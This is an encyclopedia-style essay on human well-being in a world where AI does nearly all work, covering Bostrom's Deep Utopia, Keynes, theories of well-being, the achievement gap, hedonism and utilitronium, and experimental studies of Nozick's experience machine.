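# Human welfare in the long run after advanced AI: idleness, optimised experience and competition

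## What the question is, and what it assumes

Human welfare after advanced AI is a topic in moral philosophy and in the study of the long-run future. Writers on the subject assume that machines come to do practically all useful work, and that people keep enough wealth and control to choose how they live. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *Deep Utopia* (2024), calls this a "post-instrumental" condition, in which no practical purpose requires human effort. He adds that human nature would become fully malleable, which would presumably let people change what they enjoy and want as well as what they own. Writers disagree about whether anyone could live well in such a world, and about whether a society that spent its wealth on its members' happiness could compete successfully with societies that put everything into growth.

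Two kinds of life come up repeatedly. People might be idle, with homes, food and entertainment but nothing that depends on them. Or they might pursue experience optimisation, which means arranging minds or their surroundings so that experience feels as good as possible, whatever else is true of the life. An idle person can be bored, whereas someone with optimised experience might feel busy and purposeful, because an engineer could supply those feelings too. An argument against idleness may therefore not apply to experience optimisation.

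### Three questions that people run together

A common complaint is that if machines did all the work, people would devote themselves to pleasure, waste their lives, and eventually lose everything to someone more ambitious. This combines a forecast about behaviour, a judgement about welfare and a prediction about power, each of which needs its own evidence.

The forecast may be false. People with nothing they need to do might raise large families, climb mountains or serve on parish committees. Their choices would depend on their tastes, what companies and governments offer them, and what the law allows. Even if the forecast is true, it doesn't settle whether the resulting lives would be bad.

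The judgement about welfare concerns what is bad *for the people living those lives*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Well-Being* defines well-being as what is ultimately good for a person, and separates it from moral and aesthetic value. Giving money to a development charity, for instance, may be morally good, but whether it is good for the donor remains an open question. Similarly, many people feel contempt for a population of contented loungers, but that contempt may rest on a view about duty or nobility, or on taste, none of which shows that the loungers are badly off.

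The question about power is whether a society that lives this way would survive competition. It could lose absolutely, by forfeiting its resources and dying out, or relatively, by surviving with an ever smaller share of all resources. The answer depends on growth rates, the cost of defence and whether rivals exist.

Two invented cases show that whether a way of life is good is independent of whether it lasts. In the first, the people of an island live delightful lives, but they have no defences and an expansionist neighbour, so their way of life is probably doomed. In the second, a single government rules the whole planet without rivals and keeps its subjects safe, fed and desperately bored for a million years. Their misery does nothing to bring the government down. It is therefore a mistake to infer that a way of life is bad because it would lose, or to expect one to last because it is good.

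The questions are logically independent, in that no answer to one entails an answer to another, but they may still be causally connected. A society that spends wealth on pleasant experience has less to spend on ships or laboratories, and boredom might lead to revolt. The answers also combine in judging how good the future as a whole would be. The simplest way of counting adds up well-being across people and years. On that count, ten billion people living splendidly for 200 years contribute less than ten billion living half as well for 1,000. Anyone who counts this way has to care about survival, even if they value only happiness.

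### Labour, values and valued things

All of this assumes that AI outperforms people at nearly all labour, on cost as well as quality. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith defends this assumption as a claim about the limit of technology. He argues that once machines are as good as physics and engineering permit, biological human labour will be wildly uncompetitive. A human accountant who is nearly as good as the software would still lose work to it, because she has to earn enough to pay for housing and can't work while she sleeps.

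Carlsmith is not much persuaded by the usual reply that people will go on wanting human priests and poets. That reply assumes that the customers, who are also human, will still have money to spend. He accepts that a society could keep human labour at the centre of its economy, but only by severely restricting competition for a very long time, and he doubts that this is the right path. The premise does not require every job to disappear or machines to be conscious, and it is compatible with laws that reserve some work for people.

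Carlsmith separates labour, the values that direct it, and the things those values are about, to show that "human values cannot compete" does not follow from "human labour cannot compete". In his example, a parent hires a security guard to protect their children. The guard supplies the labour, the parent's care for the children directs it, and the children are what the parent values. The children need not lose out just because they are poor fighters.

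In ordinary working life the three usually go together, so people seldom notice the distinction. A baker does the baking, does it for her own reasons, and is among the people her wages feed. Capable AI could separate the three. Carlsmith describes a world in which everyone has an AI assistant that is as competitive as anything else around. It earns money and fights off threats for its owner, then hands over the resources for her to spend as she likes. Her own labour is worthless in the market, but a highly competitive AI is working to promote her values.

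Carlsmith concedes that the picture is odd, since it treats a person's values as something one could lift out of the head and pass to a machine. It also depends on three conditions, which the guard example illustrates. First, the guard has to be loyal. For AI, this is the alignment problem of getting a system to pursue the goals its owners intend. Second, the parent has to be able to pay, and people whose work nobody needs may not keep an income. Third, protecting the children must not put the parent at such a disadvantage that a childless neighbour with an equally good guard always wins. This last condition concerns the content of the values, and it could fail even if every AI system were perfectly loyal. Separating labour from values therefore shows only that human values *need not* lose merely because human workers do.

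The premise sets no date, but figures from inside AI companies explain why people take it seriously in late 2026. The November update of OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that the company's coding agents finished 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks on their own in October, up from 23% in March, but only 25% of tasks that involved writing code for inference and serving, the software that runs finished models. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, AI that builds better AI), quotes a finding by the evaluation group METR that Anthropic was improving its models at about twice its earlier rate. He also quotes Benjamin Todd, who extrapolates Anthropic's data to nearly full automation of its research by the end of 2027. Others expect slower progress. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, asked frontier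 models to match a training technique from a human-authored paper that the models had never seen, and the best attempts reached 15% of its gains. Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, calculates that agents reach 80% reliability only on real tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 at OpenAI, far below what the fast forecasts imply. All of these figures concern AI research, which is very different from work such as nursing or plumbing.

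### What makes a life go well

Whether an idle or an optimised life would be bad for the person living it depends on what well-being is. Philosophers commonly follow Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) in sorting the answers into three families: hedonism, desire theories and objective list theories. Some theories combine these families, and the scheme has critics. *Philosophical Taxonomies of Well Being*, for example, proposes a broader classification. But the three families are a good place to start because they disagree sharply about idle and optimised lives.

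For a hedonist, well-being consists only of the balance of pleasure over pain. Jeremy Bentham, whose version is the simplest, measured a pleasure by its duration and intensity. On this view, idleness is bad only to the extent that it is tedious or lonely, so if a drug removed the tedium and loneliness, there would be no objection to idleness. A life of optimised experience would then be the best one available.

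The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses a thought experiment to show what this kind of hedonist must accept. A soul waiting to enter the world may choose eighty years of rich human life or the life of a barely sentient oyster, which is faintly pleasant and lasts as long as the soul likes. If only the quantity of pleasure counts, a long enough oyster life must be the better choice. If the human life contains a thousand times as much pleasure per year, for example, the oyster's total overtakes it after 80,000 years. Many people say they would refuse the oyster life at any length, though some hedonists accept the result.

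John Stuart Mill tried to avoid it by adding quality to Bentham's two measures, so that the pleasure of reading Shakespeare is worth more than any amount of animal comfort. If Mill is right, people who design experiences would have to aim for something richer than constant mild pleasure, and an idle society with good libraries might do well. His critics answer that if a pleasure is better because it is noble, then Mill values something other than pleasure and is no longer a hedonist.

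Desire theorists hold that a life goes well to the extent that the person gets what she wants. One motive for the view is Robert Nozick's experience machine, an imaginary device that gives its user a lifetime of convincing but unreal experience. If someone wants to write a great novel, the machine leaves that desire unfulfilled, however happy she feels, because it gives her only the impression of having written one. On this view, idleness suits a person who wants rest but not one who wants others to need her. Her desire would go completely unfulfilled under what Bostrom calls deep redundancy, in which even much of leisure loses its practical point.

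Desire theories of well-being face a problem when technology can rewrite desires. Parfit imagined a drug that gives no pleasure but creates, every morning, a strong craving for another dose, which is always free and available. Hardly anyone believes that a person has reason to become addicted to this drug, but that follows if well-being is the sum of fulfilled desires, because each morning's dose counts as a gain. A society able to edit minds could do the same on a large scale by giving people cravings that are easy to satisfy.

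One repair gives priority to desires about the shape of a whole life, so that a wish not to be an addict outweighs the daily cravings. Another counts only the desires a person would have if she knew all the relevant facts. John Rawls's case of the grass-counter tests this second repair. A brilliant Harvard mathematician, fully informed about her options, wants above all to count the blades of grass on the university's lawns. Some philosophers accept that this is the best life for her, and they should not object to a post-instrumental world full of harmless obsessions. Others think something is wrong with the theory. The encyclopedia entry agrees with Aristotle that people desire things because they think them good, and not the other way round. If so, installing a desire for idleness in someone would not make idleness good for her.

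Objective list theorists think some goods, such as knowledge and friendship, have value to a person that does not reduce to pleasure or the satisfaction of desire. What they should conclude about idleness depends on which goods they list. Friendship and knowledge do not obviously require a job. Achievement might require that the outcome matter, in which case it would become scarce. Experience optimised for pleasure alone lacks most of the listed goods, but adding pleasure to real friendships and real understanding is no loss by this standard and may well be a gain.

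Some list theorists are perfectionists, who hold that an item belongs on the list because it perfects human nature. If people can redesign their nature, as in Bostrom's world, it is unclear whether a good life perfects the inherited nature or the new one. A related dispute is whether one account of well-being fits every creature or whether humans and other beings could require different ones. If the accounts differ, either might apply to a much-altered descendant of ours.

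Critics often call objective lists elitist, because the lists imply that a thing can be good for people who neither want nor enjoy it. The charge has less political force than it seems to, since a person can believe that a life of tuned pleasure is a poor one and also that nobody has the right to stop adults from choosing it. Hybrid theorists answer the charge more directly by saying that knowledge, friendship and the other goods on the list benefit a person only when she enjoys or wants them. On this view, someone who finds friendship dull gets nothing from it until something changes how it feels to her. The technology that could give her empty pleasure could presumably make that change too, which would be a respectable use of experience optimisation.

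## Whether people can live well with nothing they need to do

The best-known statement of the worry about idleness is the economist John Maynard Keynes's *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* (1930). Keynes predicted that the standard of living in "progressive countries" would be four to eight times as high in a century. Even the eightfold rise needs growth of only about 2.1% a year. He thought that, barring major wars or a large increase in population, humanity would by then have solved the "economic problem", the struggle for subsistence, or be within sight of solving it.

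In "Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren", Keynes proposed a fifteen-hour working week as a remedy for the problem of how people would occupy themselves once they no longer had to earn a living. He thought that for ages to come people would need some work to be contented, so he suggested sharing out whatever remained in three-hour shifts, which "may put off the problem for a great while". People usually remember the fifteen-hour week as a forecast of how little work machines would leave.

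Keynes feared a general "nervous breakdown", because "we have been trained too long to strive and not to enjoy". His evidence was thin. He cited well-off wives who no longer had to cook or mend but found nothing they liked better, and rich people without duties or ties, most of whom he thought had made a mess of their freedom. But a wealthy wife in 1930 had little chance of a profession either, so the lack of housework may not explain her unhappiness. Keynes expected later generations to do better than the rich of his day. He dreaded the transition, when ordinary people might have only a few decades to discard the habits of countless generations. People who grew up with leisure might never acquire those habits.

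Keynes's forecast of wealth was much more accurate than his forecast of a fifteen-hour week. According to a Project Syndicate commentary (2014), developed countries had become about as rich as he expected, but people in work still averaged 40 hours a week, and hours had not fallen since the early 1980s. A distinction in Keynes's essay may explain this. He separated the needs people feel whatever their neighbours have from the desire to be better off than their neighbours, and he allowed that this desire may be insatiable. Since the fifteen-hour week never came, nobody has seen how a whole society would use so much free time. The closest evidence comes from studies of unemployment and windfalls.

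### From losing jobs to losing reasons

Keynes assumed that people would still have small duties and routines. In *Deep Utopia*, Bostrom first imagines a world without jobs, then one without those small duties either.

Bostrom calls the loss of jobs "shallow redundancy". According to Matthew Hammerton's review, his answer to it is a leisure culture that educates people for hobbies, art, sport, food and conversation instead of employment. Bostrom offers historical precedents for such a culture, and Bayesian Investor's *Book review* highlights two cases from his discussion, retirement and the absence of child labour. People don't see children as failures for not having jobs. But the comparison is limited, because children are preparing for something and retired people can look back on a career, and people in a fully automated society might have neither.

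Bostrom also sometimes sets a modest standard for living well. In a passage that the blogger Daniel Smith quotes, he remarks that even a life of brawling, overeating and sleeping late could be a lot better than deprivation or incessant grind under a bad boss. He is probably right, but such a life could still be a poor one.

He regards all of this as relatively superficial compared with deep redundancy, which also affects leisure and home life. Someone who jogs to keep fit could instead have tiny robots condition her body while she sleeps, and someone studying Portuguese could have AI-directed editing write the language into his brain. If a machine were a more patient and better-informed carer than any parent, even parents would no longer need to look after their children themselves for the sake of the children's health and education.

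The reasoning has the same form each time: a person does something to get a result, a machine can provide the result without the activity, and so the result no longer gives her a reason to do it. This works only when the result can be had without the activity. A person could get fit without jogging, but if she wants to run round the lake at dawn with her brother, she has to do the running herself. A child may want her father's company, which a more skilful carer can't provide. Much of Bostrom's case for optimism depends on finding results that include the activity.

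### Bostrom's five defences

According to The Independent, Bostrom arranges his replies as "five rings of defence": pleasure, richness of experience, activity done for its own sake, artificial purpose, and social and cultural ties. To see how much each can do, suppose a woman of fifty wants to play Bach's cello suites. Machines play them better than any soloist, and a brain edit could give her a soloist's technique by morning. She wonders whether to spend six years practising scales instead.

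Pleasure gives her no reason to practise the cello, because in Bostrom's world she could feel blissful every afternoon without playing. The dispute over the experience machine is partly about whether such bliss is worth having. Pleasure could at least keep her life from being dull or painful, however pointless the rest of it came to seem.

A richer experience would bring her closer to the music, since enhancement could let her hear more in a fugue than any living musician does. Scott Alexander's *Book Review* of *Deep Utopia*, in Astral Codex Ten, imagines a reader who gains the powers of a great literary critic and spends eternity with the great books. He notes that many scholars already live much like that, and nobody thinks their lives are meaningless. Bostrom is unsure whether she would run out of music worth hearing over a billion years, but suggests that she could learn to care about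 ever finer differences. He adds that some enjoyments renew themselves, since a cup of tea on one's 200th birthday may be as good as one a century earlier. None of this requires her to practise scales, and the edit might even help if players hear things that listeners miss.

The musician may have a reason to practise if she enjoys it for its own sake, which would make it what Bostrom calls an autotelic activity. If she likes the feel of the bow, she has a reason to play, but she could accept the edit that would give her the skill and then play all day. If she likes learning, with its slow improvement and small surprises, she has a reason to turn the edit down, because it would deprive her of that. Much depends on temperament. Smith reports that Bostrom has a friend who never seems bored, and such people might hardly notice deep redundancy. Others find scales tedious and practise them only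 for the result.

People with nothing they need to do can still have artificial purpose. A cellist, for example, can set herself the goal of playing the first suite at midsummer with a technique she has acquired by practice. An edit that gave her the technique directly wouldn't achieve this, because the goal includes the practice, just as a helicopter ride to the summit doesn't count as climbing Everest. An AI could also design goals that stretch her abilities, including any enhanced ones.

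Social and cultural ties supply purposes that she doesn't have to invent. Her daughter may want to hear her mother play and hear what she has learned. The Independent gives the example of a gift someone makes by hand to express a particular feeling for another person. Religious ritual also supplies purposes, since no robot can fast on a believer's behalf. So do the wishes of the dead, such as a grandmother's wish that her descendants remember her.

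These ties look like the strongest of the five defences, because the reason to practise comes from what another person actually wants. But human nature is malleable in Bostrom's world, so the daughter could edit her preference as easily as the mother could edit her fingers. People could also create such ties deliberately. Alexander describes a scheme in which one person pledges to be sad unless somebody else climbs Everest. The climber then has someone to save, and the pledger has the satisfaction of providing a purpose. Alexander finds this a little gimmicky, and suggests that a contest a whole community cares about, like the World Cup, would be more natural. Football supporters seem to care about the result already, regardless of whether the players need something to do.

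### Whether achievement survives

The most detailed account of what people might lose comes from Danaher and Nyholm (2020), in *Automation, work and the achievement gap*. They open with Lee Sedol, an 18-time world champion at the board game Go, who lost 4–1 to the program AlphaGo in 2016. He retired in 2019, saying that he would not be at the top even if he became the number one. The two philosophers then list four things that bear on how great an achievement is:

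- the value of what the person produces
- how far her own actions, as opposed to luck, produced it
- what her commitment cost her in effort, time, attention and stress
- whether she acted voluntarily

Automation at work, they argue, tends to reduce everything on this list except voluntariness. People who maintain machines become like a touring musician's road crew, who are needed for the show but don't perform in it. A warehouse worker may walk for miles, but an algorithm plans her route. Even AlphaGo's designers can't take credit for particular moves, because the program worked them out itself.

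The cellist does well on some items in the same list. She practises by choice, which many workers can't say of their jobs, and her playing results from her own actions. The value of the output is low, since one more performance adds little to a world full of perfect ones. Her time and effort are harder to assess. Danaher and Nyholm hold that time and effort add to an achievement only if they aren't arbitrary, so nobody earns extra praise by making a task harder for no reason. Her six years of scales might seem arbitrary in this sense, since an edit takes one night.

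Whether the scales are arbitrary depends on her aim. A marathon runner who declines a taxi isn't handicapping herself for no reason, because running a marathon means covering the distance on foot. Putting pebbles in her shoes would be an arbitrary handicap. Refusing the edit is likewise arbitrary for someone who only wants to hear Bach, but not for someone who wants to learn the cello.

The blog Educated Guesswork discusses a harder case, climbing Everest. Once ordinary people could make the climb, some climbers made it harder by going without supplemental oxygen. The blogger thinks that the first ascent, by Tenzing Norgay and Edmund Hillary in 1953, and a solo ascent without oxygen in 1980 are much more alike than different. If that is right, an achievement isn't hollow just because the obstacle was chosen.

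Lee Sedol's retirement is weaker evidence for the worry than it first appears. Danaher and Nyholm treat his titles as neutral in value but still count them as achievements because they displayed excellence. AlphaGo did not change that, since games against human opponents were as hard as before and he still won or lost them himself. He lost only his supremacy, which most people never had. Chess players have kept competing for a human world title since a computer beat Garry Kasparov in 1997.

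Other philosophers dispute the "achievement gap". In a 2021 reply, *Workplace automation without achievement gaps*, Daniel Tigard traces the claim to conceptual ambiguities. In *The achievement gap thesis reconsidered* (2025), Lucas Scripter separates a weak version, that automation may create some gaps, from a strong one, that it leaves fewer chances for achievement at work overall. He argues against the strong version by describing situations in which automation makes work more meaningful. His argument is reassuring for a surgeon who gets better instruments, but it is little help in a post-instrumental world, where nobody has any work.

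Miloš Agatonović (2025) writes about that world and points out that work has traditionally been a means of self-realisation. The cellist's unpaid practice develops her abilities, so it could replace work if that is what makes work valuable, but not if work is valuable because other people depend on the result.

The cellist's life would probably fall short of being meaningful on the philosopher Thaddeus Metz's theory. As Hammerton explains it, a meaningful life must be oriented towards the good in a way that produces value, and people whose efforts are entirely redundant produce none. Bostrom replies that people can also be oriented towards the good by loving and appreciating it, and that utopia would give them better opportunities to do so. His own theory, "meaning as encompassing transcendental purpose", doesn't require anyone to produce good. Hammerton thinks this theory deserves consideration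 but objects that Bostrom never systematically defends it against its competitors.

Bostrom's fallback argument is that even if life in utopia lacked some meaning, beauty and pleasure might make up for it. Hammerton thinks this argument is also missing a step, because it requires an account of how to weigh different goods against one another. Suppose a life in utopia contains ten times as much beauty as an ordinary life now but a tenth of the meaning. Nobody can say which life is better without knowing how much beauty makes up for a given loss of meaning.

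Alexander is less troubled, arguing that most people today don't transform society either and are "just sort of getting by". This understates the loss. A night nurse doesn't transform society, but her patients need her, and under deep redundancy they wouldn't.

### Games and real challenges

Danaher is more hopeful about life outside work. In *Automation and Utopia* (2019) he defends games as a setting for achievement, drawing on the philosopher Bernard Suits, who defined playing a game as the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles. Nobody needs a golf ball to be in a hole, and a golfer could simply drop it in, but the rules forbid that and so create a need for skill and nerve. If the value is in the playing, a machine that gets the ball into the hole more efficiently takes nothing away. Only people who think a process can have great value when its product has almost none will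 find this defence persuasive. In their joint paper, Danaher and Nyholm suggest that hobbies, sport, art and family projects may be the ultimate solution to the achievement gap, but warn that automation could open gaps there too.

Sport may also depend on not knowing the result in advance. Alexander asks what would happen to weightlifting if a computer could predict, from genes and training, exactly how much each person could lift in two years. The few people with the best genes would compete over who followed the programme most perfectly, and someone who missed a session for his mother's funeral could no longer win. If people had robot bodies, the richest competitor would buy the best one and win. These are serious problems for elite contests, but they matter less to the thousands who enter a city marathon knowing they won't win, and who would still have to run the distance even if they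 knew their finishing times in advance.

The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky raises a more general difficulty in his Fun Theory essays, which ask what would make a utopia worth living in. *31 Laws of Fun*, his 2009 summary of them, recommends replacing low-quality drudgery with high-quality challenge rather than eliminating work. He agrees with the defenders of games on this, but he also claims that being offered a way round a challenge makes it feel less real, even to someone who diligently refuses. If so, the edit spoils the cellist's practice just by being available. Everest is some evidence against this claim, since people value the climb even though, as Alexander observes, they could hire a helicopter. But a helicopter is less readily available to a climber than the edit is to the cellist, who could have it on any evening when she played badly.

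Some of Yudkowsky's other requirements also count against a life of games. He thinks that one great video game after another doesn't make a life story, because the episodes have no lasting consequences. He wants people to plan their own futures, which is hard to reconcile with goals that an AI has designed for them. He also thinks human minds should not have to compete on equal terms with vastly superior ones, which was Lee Sedol's complaint. Yudkowsky sees two ways to address this. A society could keep the machines well away from the activities in which humans compete, or it could change people's emotions so that they no longer mind being unnecessary.

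People could bar the machines from certain places. Bostrom mentions such zones only in passing, but Alexander likes them better than anything else in the book. In these zones, a climber who falls into a crevasse dies, and a farmer whose corn fails goes hungry. The arrangement is in a sense artificial, because people would enter by choice, but the risk of hunger gives a farmer inside an ordinary reason to weed. This largely answers the objection that self-imposed purposes are arbitrary. People already choose to emigrate or start a business, and they face real demands as a result.

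The danger would also be real. Alexander asks what should happen if the dying climber changes her mind and calls for help, and whether the law should permit zones where nobody would answer. Children who grew up on the farms would not have chosen to live there, and a parent who withheld available medicine from a sick child to give family life some stakes would seriously wrong the child. Arguing over rules for such places might itself keep people occupied. Alexander notes that politics is a plausible source of meaning and that Bostrom barely discusses it.

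People who find their purpose in rescuing others would find it hardest to adjust. In *31 Laws of Fun*, Yudkowsky accepts that few people would need rescuing in a good future, and he expects altruists to care about friends, truth and common projects instead. A doctor might feel the loss if nobody fell ill again, but that would be a poor reason to preserve disease.

Fun Theory is based on what people would want on reflection, according to the introduction that the user PeerInfinity copied to the LessWrong wiki. Many readers today want others to need them, so a future without challenges does badly by that test. Bayesian Investor's review of Bostrom makes a related complaint, that Bostrom tries too hard to satisfy the values of the people who now debate utopia and AI, when those values are mostly adaptations to recent conditions. Bostrom mentions in passing that some Eastern cultures discourage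 attachment to purpose, which Bayesian Investor considers a stronger argument than Bostrom's main ones. Anyone who lived for millions of years might come to feel quite differently about purpose.

If the cellist gradually stopped wanting to be useful, and was content, it would be hard to say what had gone wrong. She could also have that wish removed overnight. Yudkowsky considers tampering with people's minds far more fraught than changing their surroundings, and would first see what changing the surroundings could achieve.

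## Whether experience should be optimised directly

Hedonists have reason to reverse Yudkowsky's order and start with the mind. If how a life feels is all that ultimately matters, a warm house or a good marriage benefits someone only through the feelings it gives her, and those feelings often fade as she gets used to it. In *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, the philosopher Dan Weijers (2014) remarks that people who win a lot of money tend to feel happier until they get used to it or squander it, and then feel about as happy as before.

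Suppose a woman's mood averages six out of ten. A new house lifts it to eight, but over the next year it sinks steadily back to six, so she has gained an average of one point for one year. If a doctor could instead raise the level her mood returns to, from six to eight, she would gain two points in every year she had left. Counting only how she feels, over forty years that is worth as much to her as eighty new houses.

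The argument for optimising experience directly is weaker where people don't adapt to their circumstances. If a bad back or a cruel boss keeps making someone unhappy for decades, removing the problem brings a lasting gain without altering their brain. In a rich post-instrumental world, though, most such problems would already be gone, and further improvement would have to come largely from changing how people respond to what they have.

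Hedonists support their premise by separating what is good in itself from what is good for its results. *Analytic Hedonism and Observable Moral Facts*, an essay on utilitarianism.net, defines intrinsic goodness as goodness that does not depend on helping to create, cause or constitute anything else. Money is good because it buys a holiday, and a holiday is good because it is restful, but it seems odd to ask what feeling rested and happy is good *for*. Critics reply that it seems just as odd to ask what friendship is good for.

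*Naturalistic Arguments for Ethical Hedonism*, another essay on the same site, makes a more ambitious argument, concluding that pleasure is goodness. It treats pleasant feelings as representing something, as sights and sounds do. It argues that they can't accurately represent their causes, because what pleases one person disgusts another, but that they could be accurate for everyone if each represented only itself, much as a quotation reproduces the words it quotes. Anyone who doubts that pleasure represents anything can reject the first premise. Even someone who accepts the whole account might still think that pleasure is one good among several.

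### Happier minds or happy matter

David Pearce, who wrote *The Hedonistic Imperative* (1995), wants to abolish suffering by redesigning the mind's system of motivation. Evolution left animals with a system that relies on pain and discontent. Pearce would replace it with "information-sensitive gradients of intelligent bliss", a phrase quoted in the Effective Altruism Forum's profile *David Pearce*. He contrasts this with bliss that stays at its maximum whatever happens.

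The gradients matter because feelings carry information. At present, someone who puts her hand on a hot stove might drop from two to minus eight on a scale from minus ten to ten. After Pearce's redesign, she might drop from nine to six. Six would feel better than most of her life does now but worse than nine, so she would still have a reason to move her hand. If she were permanently at ten, a burn would not make her feel any worse, and she would need someone else to look after her.

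Pearce stresses that his project is compatible with very different values. A nun could go on praying and a chess player could go on hating to lose, though losing would only slightly lower a very good mood. It is an open question whether such small dips would motivate people strongly enough, and whether everyone would want to feel losses so mildly. A father who felt only slightly less wonderful than usual at his daughter's funeral would be spared a great deal of pain, but if he imagined the funeral now, he might think he ought to feel much worse.

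A more radical idea is utilitronium, also called hedonium, which is hypothetical matter organised to produce the most happiness per unit of resources. People usually imagine it as fairly uniform. The happiness it produced would involve no career or friends, and perhaps no thoughts.

Classical utilitarianism seems to favour utilitronium over Pearce's happy people because it combines hedonism with the view that equal amounts of happiness count equally wherever they occur, and that the right choice produces the largest total. Matter and energy are limited, so the largest total comes from getting the most happiness out of each kilogram. A human brain spends much of its energy on other tasks, such as balance, eyesight and remembering where things are. If some other arrangement of the same matter produced a thousand times as much happiness, leaving it as a human brain would forgo 99.9% of that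 happiness. The same reasoning counts against Pearce's redesigned humans, whose brains would still have to perform these tasks.

A person can accept hedonism about well-being and reject all of this, because the adding-up rule is a further claim about morality. Hedonism implies that a better mood would be good for a person, but not that she would benefit if someone turned her atoms into a happy substance that wasn't her. Utilitarians who care only about ending suffering could stop once Pearce's project had succeeded, whereas classical utilitarians would have to keep increasing happiness until no more was possible.

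The case for uniform matter also rests on guesses about consciousness. Nobody knows whether such matter could feel anything, or whether intense happiness requires something as complicated as a person. If the best pleasures are intellectual, as Mill thought, the most efficient utilitronium might be a population of beings who read and think. A utilitarian could also decide that an exact duplicate of an experience adds less value than a new one, which would favour variety. Few people would volunteer to become utilitronium, so the practical choice a society faces may instead be whether to convert a lifeless planet into it.

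### Nozick's machine and its target

The standard objection to the view that only feelings matter is the experience machine, from Nozick's *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). Its user floats in a tank while neuropsychologists stimulate her brain through electrodes. Everyone else can use a machine too, so she needn't stay outside to look after them. In the 1974 version, she comes out briefly every two years to choose what happens next. In *The Examined Life* (1989), Nozick has her choose once for the rest of her life, and she won't remember choosing.

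Nozick thought people would refuse to enter the experience machine, and he gave three reasons. They want to do certain things, not just have the experience of doing them. They also want to be a certain sort of person, and he thought someone floating in a tank is not brave, kind or witty. The machine also confines its user to a world that people have made and cuts her off from any deeper reality. Agheli's *An Intentionalist Refutation of the Experience Machine Debate* uses the example of a prize to illustrate the lack of what Nozick called "actual contact". Someone who receives a prize in the tank feels the emotion but has done none of the work.

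According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine*, the thought experiment targets the view that only how experiences feel from the inside contributes directly to well-being. This view is broader than hedonism. People who hold it can agree that winning a Nobel Prize makes a scientist's life better, but only because of what it causes her to feel. On their view, a convincing hoax that made her feel exactly the same would have been just as good for her.

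Nozick's argument needs more than the fact that people refuse the experience machine. Weijers and Nicholls (2018), in *Freebie Problem*, break it into steps. One premise is that the vast majority of reasonable people prefer reality when told to ignore their responsibilities to others. Another is that the best explanation of this preference is that reality matters to them in itself. The argument then has to move from what matters to people to what is good for them. This last step has to be that the value of reality best explains why so many people care about it. It can't be a strict deduction, because most people also want to be rich, and it doesn't follow that anyone who doesn't is making a mistake.

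For decades, philosophers thought the experience machine was enough to refute hedonism. Weijers lists 28 authors who treated it as decisive, and *AI Wellbeing* (2025) still uses it against hedonism, arguing that "many of us" judge life in the machine to be considerably worse. Experiments since 2010 have raised doubts about how many people refuse the machine and why.

### What people choose, and why

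People who care about reality should want to leave a machine if they discover they are already in one. Adam Kolber suggested this reversal in 1994, and de Brigard (2010), in *If you like it, does it matter if it's real?*, tried it on undergraduates who, according to The Chronicle of Higher Education, had no previous exposure to philosophy. He asked them to imagine learning that a machine had produced their whole life so far. In the part of the wording quoted in the blog post *a response to experience machine* (2022), an official apologises for connecting the wrong person and offers a choice between going back to real life and staying, in which case the staff will remove all memory of the conversation.

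When the students knew nothing about their real life outside the experience machine, 54% chose to return to it. The figure was 50% when their real life was that of a multimillionaire artist in Monaco, and 13% when it was life in a maximum-security prison. *Experience Machine Experiments* (Weijers, 2018) reports that only 24 students received each version, so the difference between 54% and 50% is one person.

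De Brigard explains the results by status quo bias, an irrational preference for leaving things as they are. People outside the machine choose not to enter, and many people already inside choose to remain. He concludes that refusing Nozick's offer is not evidence that people value being in touch with reality. In a later chapter, *Reality Doesn't Matter* (2025), he adds risk aversion as another possible cause.

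If De Brigard is right, Nozick loses one piece of evidence, but it doesn't follow that reality is worthless, or even that people don't value it. In two of the groups, about half the students said they would leave the only life they had ever known, and some of them had no promise of a better one. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports only that the share choosing reality fell to 13% in the reversed case. That figure comes from the group whose reality was a prison, and a person can value reality a good deal without choosing it when it means prison. De Brigard also didn't put Nozick's original question to his students, so comparing his results with the usual rate of refusal means comparing different people.

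Some of this preference for the status quo is also probably rational. A man who has been married for thirty years would not swap his wife for an equally pleasant stranger, and few people would call him biased. Someone who left the machine would likewise lose everyone they seemed to know. In another version, de Brigard told students that life outside was not at all like the life they had experienced, and 59% chose to stay. In 2011 Basil Smith ran a similar test on a more varied group in two countries, putting more emphasis on having to start life anew, and 71% chose to stay. Weijers takes the similar results as some evidence that students are fairly representative. The results also suggest that the prospect of starting again puts people off leaving.

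Weijers ran his own experiments to find out what else was influencing people. In August 2012 he gave first-year marketing and philosophy students one of seven scenarios and asked them to explain their answers. Of the 79 who read Nozick's original, 66 (84%) preferred reality. But about a third of those who refused the machine gave reasons the scenario had ruled out, such as the worry that it might break down. Others said they had responsibilities to other people, and 9% thought coming out every two years would be depressing. Weijers also counted people who called the machine scary or unnatural as overreacting to the story. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy fairly objects that the machine's artificiality was one of Nozick's own reasons for refusing.

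Weijers then wrote a scenario intended to remove these influences. A stranger called Boris has unknowingly spent half his life in a machine and half in reality, and nearly all his most enjoyable experiences happened in the machine. He must now choose one or the other for good. The students had to say what was best for Boris himself, ignoring his family and friends and assuming that the machines always work. About 55% of the roughly 80 students chose the machine.

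That is about 40 percentage points more than the 16% who would plug in on Nozick's version. In Weijers's intermediate scenarios, removing irrelevant details while still asking people about themselves accounted for 16 points of the increase. Asking about a stranger added 12, and dividing the stranger's past evenly between machine and reality added another 12. That last change was the one aimed most directly at status quo bias, and it produced less than a third of the effect. Asking about a stranger may weaken that bias too, but it may also change the question, since a person might want comfort for a stranger and something more demanding for herself.

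In an earlier run, Weijers described the decisions people made inside the machine as truly autonomous, rather than as only feeling autonomous. With that wording, 75 of 124 students (about 60%) chose the machine for Boris. The difference from 55% is too small to show much. Weijers concludes that his improved scenario gives no strong evidence for or against the view that only feelings matter.

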